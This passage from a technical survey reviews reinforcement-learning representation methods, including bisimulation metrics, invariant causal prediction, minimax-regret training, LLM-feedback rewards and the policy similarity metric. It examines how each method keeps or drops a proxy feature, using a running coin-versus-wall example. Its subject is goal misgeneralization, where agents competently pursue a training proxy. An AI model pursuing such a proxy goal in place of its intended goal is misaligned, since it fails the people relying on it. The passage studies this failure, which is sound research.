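Zhang and colleagues hope that a few environments will be enough, whereas earlier studies found that standard agents needed many thousands before they generalized. They also show that a learned dynamics model's error in a new environment is at most its training error plus 2L times the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of abstract states in the two environments. Here L limits how quickly the dynamics can vary from one abstract state to another. They concede that the requirements for this bound are hard to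 guarantee in practice.

### Finding the causes of reward, then their causes

The linear algorithm assumes that the variables are already known, as in a table of positions and speeds, and that they affect each other and the reward linearly. It works backwards from the reward:

1. Label each recorded step with the environment it came from.
2. Use invariant causal prediction to find the variables that cause the reward, and add them to the set to keep.
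3. For each variable added, use the same method to find which variables at one step cause its value at the next, and add those too.
4. Stop when no new variables appear.

In the windy corridor, where walls stop coins, the algorithm uses the reward to identify the coin as relevant, then uses the coin to identify the wall. Like exact bisimulation, it therefore keeps a proxy that helps bring about the goal.

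Each use of the method could give a wrong result, so with n variables the algorithm divides the allowed error rate α by n. The larger drawback is running time, because the number of subsets doubles with each added variable. Ten variables have 1,024 subsets, and thirty have over a billion.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the algorithm can identify exactly the causal ancestors of reward if the training environments vary enough. In their counterexample for insufficient variation, one variable has the same value in every training environment. An abstraction that includes this variable can still satisfy both conditions in training, but may fail in a new environment where the value differs.

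### Hiding the environment from the encoder

The nonlinear algorithm starts from images, so it has to learn its features. It trains these parts together:

- a shared encoder φ, whose features should describe the hidden state, with one dynamics model for all environments;
- a separate encoder and dynamics model for each environment, to represent everything else;
- a decoder that combines the predictions of both dynamics models to reconstruct the next image;
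- a reward model that uses only the shared features and the action;
- a classifier C that tries to guess the environment from the shared features.

The shared encoder tries to make the classifier's guesses as uncertain as possible. Its loss is

J = J_D + α_R J_R − α_C H(C(φ)),

where J_D is the error in the reconstructed image, J_R is the error in the predicted reward, and H is the entropy of the classifier's output. With two environments, the entropy is highest when the classifier gives each a probability of ½.

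The adversary here is trained to predict the environment from the features that the policy will use, whereas in Task Informed Abstractions it was trained to predict reward from the discarded features.

Suppose half the episodes in both A and B have a coin. An encoder that keeps both the coin and the wall reveals which environment an episode came from, because they occur together only in A. An encoder that keeps only the coin or only the wall doesn't reveal this. The classifier therefore discourages keeping both but doesn't favour the coin over the wall. The reward loss favours the coin, because across the two environments half the rewards come with a wall and half without, so the wall alone doesn't help to predict the reward.

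If coins are rarer in B, as in the table, the presence of a coin is evidence of which environment an observation came from. A classifier that guesses A when there is a coin and B when there isn't would be right 65% of the time. The difference in coin frequency that helped invariant causal prediction identify the coin now pushes the encoder to drop it from the representation. Whether the encoder does so depends on the weights α_R and α_C.

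### Backgrounds, camera angles and a misleading copy

Zhang and colleagues tested the linear algorithm on a system with three variables. Each of the first two equals its own previous value plus noise. The third equals the second's previous value plus noise, and it affects nothing. The algorithm used data from three training environments with different noise and kept the first two variables. The researchers then set the third variable to new values. A linear predictor trained on the selected variables had no generalization error, while an ordinary one trained on all three had large errors. Even a weight of 0.01 on the irrelevant variable produces an error of 10 if someone sets that variable to 1,000.

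The nonlinear algorithm was tested on predicting the movements of a simulated running robot against randomly chosen background colours. A model trained with two backgrounds predicted better against new backgrounds than one trained by the same method with a single background, which provided no way to separate the background from the robot's dynamics. It also did better than a model trained on the pooled data from both environments. In an imitation task with two camera angles in training and a third in the test, the method's errors grew more slowly than those of the alternatives. The colours and angles were unrelated to the reward, so these experiments test how the method handles distractors.

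Pooling the data can also fail when a proxy is easier to read than the intended feature. Suppose half of all states have a coin, but the encoder's coin detector is right in only 80% of images. The wall is always clear, and it agrees with the coin 95% of the time in one environment and 85% in the other. With equal amounts of data from each, predictions based on the wall are wrong 10% of the time, compared with 20% for the coin detector, so pooled training favours the wall. Only the wall's reliability changes between environments, however. If the wall agrees with the coin only 10% of the time after training, an agent that relies on the wall will be wrong 90% of the time, while one that relies on the coin detector will still be wrong 20% of the time.

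Invariant risk minimization, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, searches for the most accurate features that have the same best predictor in every environment. Here it would select the coin detector.

In the Cartpole experiment, the agent has to swing the pole up, and it receives a short list of state variables instead of an image. Zhang and colleagues added a copy of the last variable, multiplied by 1 in one training environment and by 2 in the other. They also added noise to the original variable but not to the copy, which gave the agent a reason to use the copy. In the test, they multiplied the copy by 3. An agent that had learned to halve the copy would overestimate the true value by 50%.

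The researchers measured the generalization gap, the difference between training and test performance. Over ten random seeds, their method had a much smaller gap than soft actor-critic trained on the pooled data or a version with invariant risk minimization. Soft actor-critic failed the test even when they left out the noise.

This test resembles the coin and the wall more closely than any of the background tests do, because the copy carries information that the agent needs in training. But the researchers measured rewards and did not test whether a failing agent competently pursued another goal. An agent that misjudges how the pole is moving may simply drop it, which would be a failure of capability. The two scales used in training also provided evidence that the copy was unreliable, and there would have been none if both environments had used a scale of 1.

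### Showing the encoder two views of the same state

Mahajan and Zhang (2023), in *Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, used a simulator to render each state in two ways, for example with different background objects, and modified DBC's loss to use both views. The encoder has to give both views of a state the same encoding. The distance between the encodings of any two states also has to match their bisimulation distance, whether the states are shown in the same kind of view or in different kinds.

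Suppose the training states contain either both a coin and a wall, (1,1), or neither, (0,0), and the designers use the simulator to draw each state twice, once with a wall and once without. An encoder that encodes only the wall places the two views of the coin at distance 1, when the correct distance is 0. An encoder that encodes only the coin makes no error. The paired views therefore separate the two features, even though the agent never earns a reward for a coin without a wall.

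The designers supply the missing information by declaring that the wall is only a matter of appearance. If they mistakenly had the simulator vary the coin in the same way, the same loss would push the encoder to drop the coin. Mahajan and Zhang still take their target distances from the training reward and assume that no observation can come from two different states.

### Training against the worst levels

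Designers who don't know about the wall can't choose environments that vary it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose using an adversary to find levels where the agent does badly. This requires the true reward, but no one has to identify the proxy first.

It measures the agent's regret, which is the best expected return possible in a level minus the return the agent's policy gets there:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

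where θ is the level. Ordinary training maximizes the average return over a fixed distribution of levels. Minimax regret training instead looks for the policy whose regret is smallest when the adversary can choose any distribution of levels. An adversary that simply looked for low returns might choose mazes where nobody could reach the cheese. Those mazes have no regret, because even the best policy earns nothing.

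In the four-state example with a penalty of 0.5 for taking, a policy that follows the wall loses 0.5 in each separating state. If these make up 1% of the states, its average loss is 0.005, and ordinary training might stop there. An adversary that chooses only separating states raises the average loss to 0.5.

The paper proves that if a policy can observe which level it is in, and its worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, then its regret is at most ε under any later distribution of the same levels. Because the policy can observe the level, some policy is optimal in all of them, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. The trained policy's worst-case regret is therefore at most ε, and its regret under any other distribution can't be higher. If the policy can't observe the whole level, the bound also includes the regret that no policy could avoid.

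The experiments used three gridworlds: a mouse seeking cheese that usually lay in a corner, a mouse seeking cheese that usually lay on a dish, and a version of keys and chests. The researchers tested two kinds of adversary. Prioritized level replay keeps a collection of levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly. ACCEL also makes small random edits to these levels. Both methods require an estimate of the best possible return in each level. The researchers used either the highest return the agent had achieved in that level or the exact value, computed with a graph algorithm.

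In the corner task, every regret-based method succeeded when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, about a tenth of the share ordinary training needed. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%, but in most environments nobody can calculate the exact regret.

ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests. The levels that mattered had few chests, so the agent rarely achieved a high return by chance. If the agent could open three chests in a level but had never opened more than one, its estimated regret would be zero whenever it opened one, and the adversary would get no reward for choosing that level.

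The other weakness is that these methods may not find any distinguishing levels. Prioritized level replay can only repeat levels that the generator has produced, so it fails if none of them separates the cheese from the corner. ACCEL can still succeed in that case, but only if its edits can move the cheese away from the corner. The edits in the main experiments could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

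These agents did not use bisimulation, but the adversary would change the data for a bisimulation encoder too. By the earlier formula, the loss for reading only the wall rises from 0.0198 when 1% of states are separating states to 0.5 when half of them are. It falls to zero if all of them are, because the coin and the wall then always disagree and either one reveals the other. An agent could then learn to take whenever there is no wall. That policy has high regret in (1,1) and (0,0), so an accurate adversary would bring those states back.

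If the reward function rewards p, the adversary searches for states in which the agent wrongly goes for the coin. Training with minimax regret would then make the agent follow the wall even more reliably.

### Asking a language model which behaviour is better

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, consider designers who have no usable reward function outside the training mazes. They get new reward information from a language model, GPT-4 Turbo. They tested this in Langosco and colleagues' maze, varying the cheese region in the upper right corner from size 1, where the cheese never moved, to size 10.

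They trained an agent for two thirds of its 75 million steps and then proceeded as follows:

1. They described the task to GPT-4, gave it text versions of the agent's routes, and asked how the training might fail to generalize. In 80% of queries, it pointed out that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable.
2. They ran the agent in mazes with the cheese anywhere and recorded 158 routes, from which they formed 1,800 pairs.
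3. GPT-4 chose the better route in each pair. It tended to prefer whichever came second, so they asked about each pair in both orders.
4. They trained a reward model on these choices, using the preference formula described earlier.
5. They finished training the agent in the original mazes, with the learned reward in place of the old one.

When the cheese could be anywhere, this agent earned more reward than an ordinarily trained one for seven of the ten region sizes. The largest gain was at size 4, and there was no gain at size 1.

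The agreement result explains the failure at size 1. GPT-4's choices may have taught the reward model to prefer cheese to corners, but the agent went back to mazes where the cheese was always in the corner, so it made no difference which of the two the model rewarded. An encoder trained with bisimulation would have the same problem unless its data included the new mazes, labelled with the new reward.

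The language model was also an imperfect judge. It correctly determined whether a route reached the cheese in 77 of 100 examples, although it could solve only 10% of the mazes itself. Nait El Barj and Sautory take this as a sign that a model can supervise a task it can't perform. Current models may judge better than GPT-4 Turbo, which dates from 2023. But the method also depends on the prompt, which stated that the goal was the cheese. Without that information, the model would have had to guess what the designers wanted.

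### Measuring the distance between training and deployment

If designers can describe both the training task and the task the agent will face later, they can compare the two directly. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, define the distance between a state s in one task and a state s′ in another as

d(s, s′) = max over a of [ |R₁(s, a) − R₂(s′, a)| + γ W₁(d)(P₁(s, a), P₂(s′, a)) ].

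This is the ordinary metric with the rewards and transitions of task 1 on one side and those of task 2 on the other. The distance bounds the difference between the optimal values of the two states. It also bounds the loss from reusing a policy. Suppose the agent treats each new state s′ as the training state f(s′). Its largest loss in the new task is then at most

2/(1 − γ) × (the largest distance between f(s′) and s′) + (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) × (its largest loss in training).

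In the four-state example, suppose the training task contains only (1,1) and (0,0), while the new task contains all four states and rewards the coin. Taking still carries a penalty of 0.5. An encoder that reads the coin groups (1,0) with (1,1) and (0,1) with (0,0). The states in each pair are at distance 0 in the new task, so a policy that is optimal in training loses nothing. An encoder that reads the wall groups (1,0) with (0,0), which are at distance 1. With γ = 0.9, the bound on the loss is then 20, although the actual loss is only 0.5.

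Tao and colleagues tested the bound on random tasks with 20 states and five actions, with 100 trials for each of nine discount factors. The bound held in every trial, but an earlier measure of task similarity sometimes fell below the actual loss.

They suggest comparing a simulator with the real world before moving a robot from one to the other, using samples where the exact transitions are unknown. For a task with 20 states, γ = 0.9 and reward differences of at most 1, their sampling guarantee requires about 6 million samples of each action in each state to bring the error below 1 with 95% confidence, assuming the rewards are already known.

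The formula contains R₂, the reward in the new task, which the training data can't provide for states that never occurred in training. If we use the wall reward for R₂ in the example, the distances swap, so (1,0) is at distance 0 from (0,0) and at distance 1 from (1,1). Under the metric, the encoder that reads the wall would then be acceptable and the one that reads the coin would not.

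## Abstractions built from signals other than the training reward

The encoders described so far use training rewards to determine whether two states are equivalent, so they can't distinguish a coin from a wall if the two never affect the reward differently. Some researchers have replaced this comparison with one based on optimal actions, on many possible goals, or on what the agent can control. Each replacement changes which features an encoder keeps, but not all of them help it keep the coin.

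### Comparing optimal actions

Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the policy similarity metric. Two states are close under this metric if the optimal policy π* acts alike in both and continues to act alike in the states that follow:

d*(x, y) = DIST(π*(x), π*(y)) + γ W₁(d*)(P^π*(x), P^π*(y)),

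where P^π*(x) is the distribution of next states under π*. When the agent chooses from a short list of actions, DIST is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the policy chooses each action with the same probability in both states and 1 if it never chooses the same action. The equation is the one for on-policy bisimulation with the reward difference taken out, and the same contraction argument shows that it has a single solution.

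A simple video game shows why this might help. An agent moves right across the screen and has to jump over an obstacle at exactly the right distance. It earns a reward of 1 for every step and a bonus of 100 for reaching the right edge, and the episode ends if it touches the obstacle.

An optimal agent always clears the obstacle, so its future rewards depend only on its distance from the edge. On-policy bisimulation therefore puts two states at distance zero if the agent is equally far from the edge in both, even if it must jump in one and keep walking in the other. It also separates states that need the same behaviour. Suppose the obstacle is equally far ahead in two states, but the edge is 30 steps away in one and 40 in the other. With γ = 0.99, the distance between these states is about 149, because the agent receives the bonus at different times, and it would be about 7 without the bonus.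 The policy similarity metric assigns the same two states a distance of zero.

The game has 286 versions, one for each combination of 26 obstacle positions and 11 floor heights. Agarwal and colleagues computed the metric from optimal play in 18 of them, trained agents to imitate that play, and tested them on the other 268. An extra loss pulled the encoding of each state towards its closest match in another version and away from the rest. The table gives the percentage of test versions solved, averaged over 100 runs. All three agents also trained on randomly recoloured images.

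| Training method | Test versions between the training ones | Test versions mostly outside their range | Random split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoloured images only | 50.7 | 33.7 | 71.3 |
| With on-policy bisimulation | 41.4 | 17.4 | 33.4 |
| With the policy similarity metric | 87.0 | 52.4 | 83.4 |

The metric alone doesn't explain the result. Training the encoder to match the metric's distances exactly, as DBC does with bisimulation distances, lowered the first figure from 87.0% to 17.5%. The metric also requires an optimal policy, or at least a good one, for the training tasks, but distances computed from a policy that chose the wrong action 40% of the time still gave nearly the same generalization.

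In another version of the game, the agent had to jump over red obstacles but run into green ones. Training on recoloured images taught agents to ignore colour, and they solved 6.2% of the red test versions. Agents trained with the policy similarity metric and no recolouring solved 37.9%. The metric preserved information about colour because the optimal action depended on it.

In the four-state example with a penalty of 0.5 for taking, the optimal policy chooses "take" in both coin states and "leave" in the other two. The policy similarity metric therefore keeps the coin and drops the wall. Shaping by 0.5p put (1,1) and (1,0) at distance 0.5 under bisimulation, but shaping of this kind doesn't change the best actions, so the policy similarity metric still drops the wall and keeps the coin.

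### When both goals call for the same actions

Now suppose training includes only (1,1) and (0,0). Whether an agent seeks coins or walls, its optimal action is to take in (1,1) and leave in (0,0). The agreement result therefore also holds with optimal actions in place of rewards, and an encoder can again read either feature.

The policy similarity metric can even miss evidence in the reward. With the coin in cell 3 of the corridor and the agent in cell 1, "always step right" is optimal whether the goal is the coin or the wall. Comparing actions therefore cannot distinguish the two goals there, although comparing rewards can.

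Demonstrations can also add information. If a person who wants coins shows the agent what to do in (1,0), the action "take" rules out the wall as the goal, even if nobody records a reward. But if the policy treated as optimal comes from an agent that learned to follow walls, the metric will keep the wall. Agarwal and colleagues used learned policies in place of optimal ones on simulated robots, where they had no optimal policies.

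They also tested the metric on distractors that predicted the optimal action in training, and so resembled a proxy more closely than a background video does. The task was a control problem in which the next state and the observations were linear functions of a hidden state. Each observation contained a few reliable features and between 500 and 10,000 distractors, which were ten times larger in scale. Both the features and the distractors carried full information about the hidden state, but the formula for the distractors changed between environments.

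With one training environment, a policy can be optimal with weight α on the reliable features and 1 − α on the distractors, for any α between 0 and 1, and more data from that environment cannot narrow the choice. Agarwal and colleagues therefore trained on two environments and pushed together the encodings of observations that were at almost zero distance under the metric. These observations came from the same hidden state and differed only in the distractors. In new environments, the resulting policy's cost was within 0.03 of the ideal, while the errors of three other methods ranged from 24.8 to 32.6. The claim that training makes the policy ignore the distractors completely is a conjecture, although it held in the experiments.

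### Treating every state as a possible goal

Another approach is to train on many goals at once. Hansen-Estruch, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent a target state g along with its current state s, and a reward of 1 for reaching g. Their goal-conditioned bisimulation groups pairs (s, g) instead of single states. Closing a red drawer on the left can then be equivalent to closing a blue drawer on the right. The encoder φ takes a pair as its input, and its loss for two pairs is

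( ‖φ(s₁, g₁) − φ(s₂, g₂)‖₁ − |r₁ − r₂| − γ ‖φ(s₁′, g₁) − φ(s₂′, g₂)‖₂ )²,

where s₁′ and s₂′ are the next states. As in DBC, the update treats the last term as fixed.

A second encoder, ψ, takes a single state. Training makes ψ(g) − ψ(s) match φ(s, g) − φ(g, g), so adding the encoding of a task to the encoding of a state should give the encoding of the desired result. The researchers used this to set goals by example. They gave a simulated robot arm start and end images from one scene, and it had to make the equivalent change in another scene with different colours and positions. It succeeded 40.3% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the best alternative. When the goal was an ordinary image of the scene itself, the method did best on one task but scored 44.0% on the other, compared with 52.2% for an image-reconstruction method.

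Hansen-Estruch and colleagues also claim that the representation is sufficient for any reward that depends only on the state, if every state can be a goal and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Their proof treats such a reward as a list with one number for each state. They argue that the best policy for this reward is a series of policies that each reach a particular state, and that the agent has learned all of these.

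The second step can fail when transitions are random. Suppose one action leads to room 1 or room 2 with probability ½ each, a second leads to room 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise to an empty room, and a third does the same for room 2. If rooms 1 and 2 each give a reward of 1, the first action is the best, although it is not the best way to reach either room. The conclusion may still be true, since a representation that distinguishes all states is sufficient for any reward. But the proof doesn't analyse the training losses, so it doesn't show that a trained encoder distinguishes them. The claim also doesn't cover rewards that depend on the action. It covers a reward for taking a coin only if the next state records that the agent has taken it.

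This approach can help with proxies because the agent can practise reaching a coin without a wall, even if the designers' reward has never distinguished coins from walls. However, that state must occur in the data. If the agent has only met states with both a coin and a wall (1,1) or neither (0,0), those are its only possible goals, and an encoder that detects only the wall can tell them apart.

A different limitation described in the paper is that the number of steps needed to finish a task affects how similar it looks to others, so two tasks of the same kind may be far apart because one takes longer.

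### Keeping what the agent can control

An encoder can also do without goals and keep whatever matters for control. Rudolph, Chuck and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance*, start from the inverse-dynamics loss that Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong added to prevent collapse. They train an encoder ψ to retain only what a model needs to infer the agent's action from two successive states. Used alone, this encoder is short-sighted: it registers an obstacle only when the agent is right next to it. Their action-bisimulation metric extends its range:

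d(s, t) = (1 − c) ‖ψ(s) − ψ(t)‖₁ + c × (the average over actions a of W₁(d)(P(s, a), P(t, a))).

The metric uses the difference between the ψ encodings in place of the difference in rewards, and c sets how much later differences count. The average gives every action equal weight, so the metric doesn't depend on a policy, and the encoder can learn from random movements without reward.

Rudolph and colleagues trained encoders in this way and then used them to start ordinary reinforcement learning in a grid world, a maze with and without background videos, and scans of real buildings. In each case, these agents learned faster than agents with other pretrained encoders or none. In the grid world, the new encoder responded to obstacles several cells away, while the short-sighted encoder responded only to adjacent ones.

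Rudolph and colleagues argue that an ideal encoder of this kind ignores anything that neither affects the agent's control nor is affected by it. Such an encoder ignores clouds, but like one trained with the inverse-dynamics loss alone, it may also ignore the coin and keep the wall, because only the wall affects how the agent moves. They acknowledge that their encoder may miss elements important to the task. In their experiments, the encoder kept learning during the reward-based phase, which could have restored such elements. The results therefore don't show what a frozen encoder would have kept.

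*Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation* (Abbasfar, Azimmohseni and Rohban, 2026) starts with Hansen-Estruch and colleagues' loss but replaces the difference in rewards, |r₁ − r₂|, with the difference in actions, ‖a₁ − a₂‖₁. It uses this loss to build a map of the states in which similar movements point in similar directions. Another metric compares how far and in which direction the same action moves the agent on this map from two different states. A separate part of the agent chooses the goal. Low-level skills, such as walking in one direction, receive only an encoding trained on this other metric, so they can ignore the layout of a particular maze.

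The researchers learned skills in one maze layout and then trained a controller to combine them in new layouts. The agents reached their targets 82.85% of the time on average, compared with 52.33% for HILP, an earlier method that learns skills from travel times between states. An imitation method did better in the mazes with a four-legged robot when the recorded movements were good, but almost always failed when they were poor. Success in one maze fell from 83.9% to zero when the researchers replaced the action-based representation with Hansen-Estruch and colleagues' original one. The experiments covered only mazes, and the method assumes that transitions are deterministic.

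A coin doesn't change how a robot walks, so these skills can leave out information about it. This does no harm because the controller still receives the full state and can learn to look for coins.

### Requiring equivalence under several rewards

Designers who don't want to rely on one reward function could require states to be equivalent under several. Two states then share a group only if, for every action, they give equal rewards under each reward function and have equal chances of reaching each group.

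Suppose a cloud can appear in any of the example's four states, which makes eight states in total. The cloud affects neither the rewards nor the transitions, and every action still ends the episode.

| Reward functions in the set | Number of groups | What the representation keeps |
|---|---|---|
| "Take" pays i | 2 | coin |
| "Take" pays i; "take" pays p | 4 | coin and wall |
| One function for each state, paying 1 for any action there and 0 elsewhere | 8 | coin, wall and cloud |

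Adding a reward function to the set can split groups of states but never merge them, because any grouping that passes the test for the larger set also passes it for the smaller one. The representation therefore keeps every distinction that any reward in the set requires. It is also sufficient for any new reward calculated from the old ones, such as i + p, since states with equal values of i and p have equal values of i + p. But the earlier representation, built from i + p alone, was not sufficient for i.

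A set of rewards can separate states that no single reward in the set separates. Suppose state s leads to (1,1) or (0,0) with probability ½ each, and state t leads to (1,0) or (0,1) with the same probabilities. Under i alone, s and t are bisimilar because both lead to a coin half the time. Under p alone, they are bisimilar because both lead to a wall half the time. With both rewards in the set, all four next states are in separate groups, so s and t are separated too. An agent that later earned a reward only for a coin and a wall together would need this distinction.

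The metric extends in the same way if we replace the reward difference with the largest difference under any reward in the set. The new distance is at least as large as the distance for each reward alone, so it bounds the difference between two states' optimal values under every reward in the set.

Keeping more features reduces compression. Each additional yes-or-no feature can double the number of groups, so twenty can produce more than a million. If each state has its own reward function, the designers don't have to guess which features will matter, but the representation keeps every detail, including every cloud, and is no smaller than the original problem.

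A larger set of reward functions also can't make up for missing states. If training includes only (1,1) and (0,0), then i and p are equal in every training state, so the set containing both gives the same groups as i alone. To make an encoder keep both features, the designers need data from (1,0) or (0,1) and need to evaluate both reward functions there.

Even if an encoder keeps both features, the policy may follow the wrong one. If the policy's own rewards come only from (1,1) and (0,0), it may still follow the wall, which an encoder that kept only the coin would have prevented. Keeping both features helps if later rewards distinguish the coin from the wall. Suppose all four states become equally common and taking gives a reward of i − 0.5. An agent with access to both features can learn to take only when there is a coin, for an average reward of 0.25 per episode. An agent whose frozen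 encoder keeps only the wall can't average more than 0, because a coin is present half the time whether or not there is a wall.

The later signal must itself distinguish the coin from the wall. Before the penalty, taking might be rewarded whenever there is a coin, whenever there is a wall, only when there are both, or when there is either. A single reward of 1 in (1,0), where there is a coin but no wall, shows that the reward doesn't require a wall, but it could still be given for either feature. A reward of 0 in (0,1), where there is a wall but no coin, rules that out and leaves only the coin.

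### Making a named feature irrelevant

The opposite approach is to change the task so that an unwanted feature stops mattering. Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues apply this idea to decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024). They try to make applicants from different social groups bisimilar under the agent's policy. If the bisimulation distance between two applicants is zero, the agent's expected return is the same for both, which is how the paper defines fairness between groups.

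The method, called Bisimulator, leaves the learning algorithm alone and changes what it learns from. It matches applicants at similar ranks within their own groups, for example by credit score, and reduces the differences between them in two ways:

- It adds a learned correction to the reward, which can depend on the applicant's group.
- It adjusts how the applicant's observed features change, for example by raising the recorded credit score of a disadvantaged applicant more after a repayment. The applicant's actual chance of repaying stays the same.

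In a lending simulation, a standard agent gave loans to 95% of the applicants in the advantaged group who would have repaid, but only 42% of those in the other group. Bisimulator raised both figures to 100%. Lending to everyone would also give 100% on this measure, but the agent's return fell only from 3,869 to 3,583, so it still made a profit. Correcting the reward without adjusting the observations closed the gap just as well. In a simulation of college admissions, the corresponding gap fell from 78 percentage points to zero.

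Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues assume that the algorithm can observe each applicant's group. They note that simply hiding the group from a decision-maker is largely ineffective. Hiding the wall could similarly fail if its shadow were still visible.

To apply the method to the coin and the wall, the designers would have to specify that the wall shouldn't matter, observe it, and match states that differ in the wall but not in the coin. If the reward for "take" is 0.9i + 0.1p, subtracting 0.1p makes the matched states bisimilar and leaves a reward of 0.9i, which depends only on the coin. If the reward for "take" is p, removing the wall's influence leaves a constant reward, so bisimulation merges all four states, and the designers would still have to add a reward for the coin.
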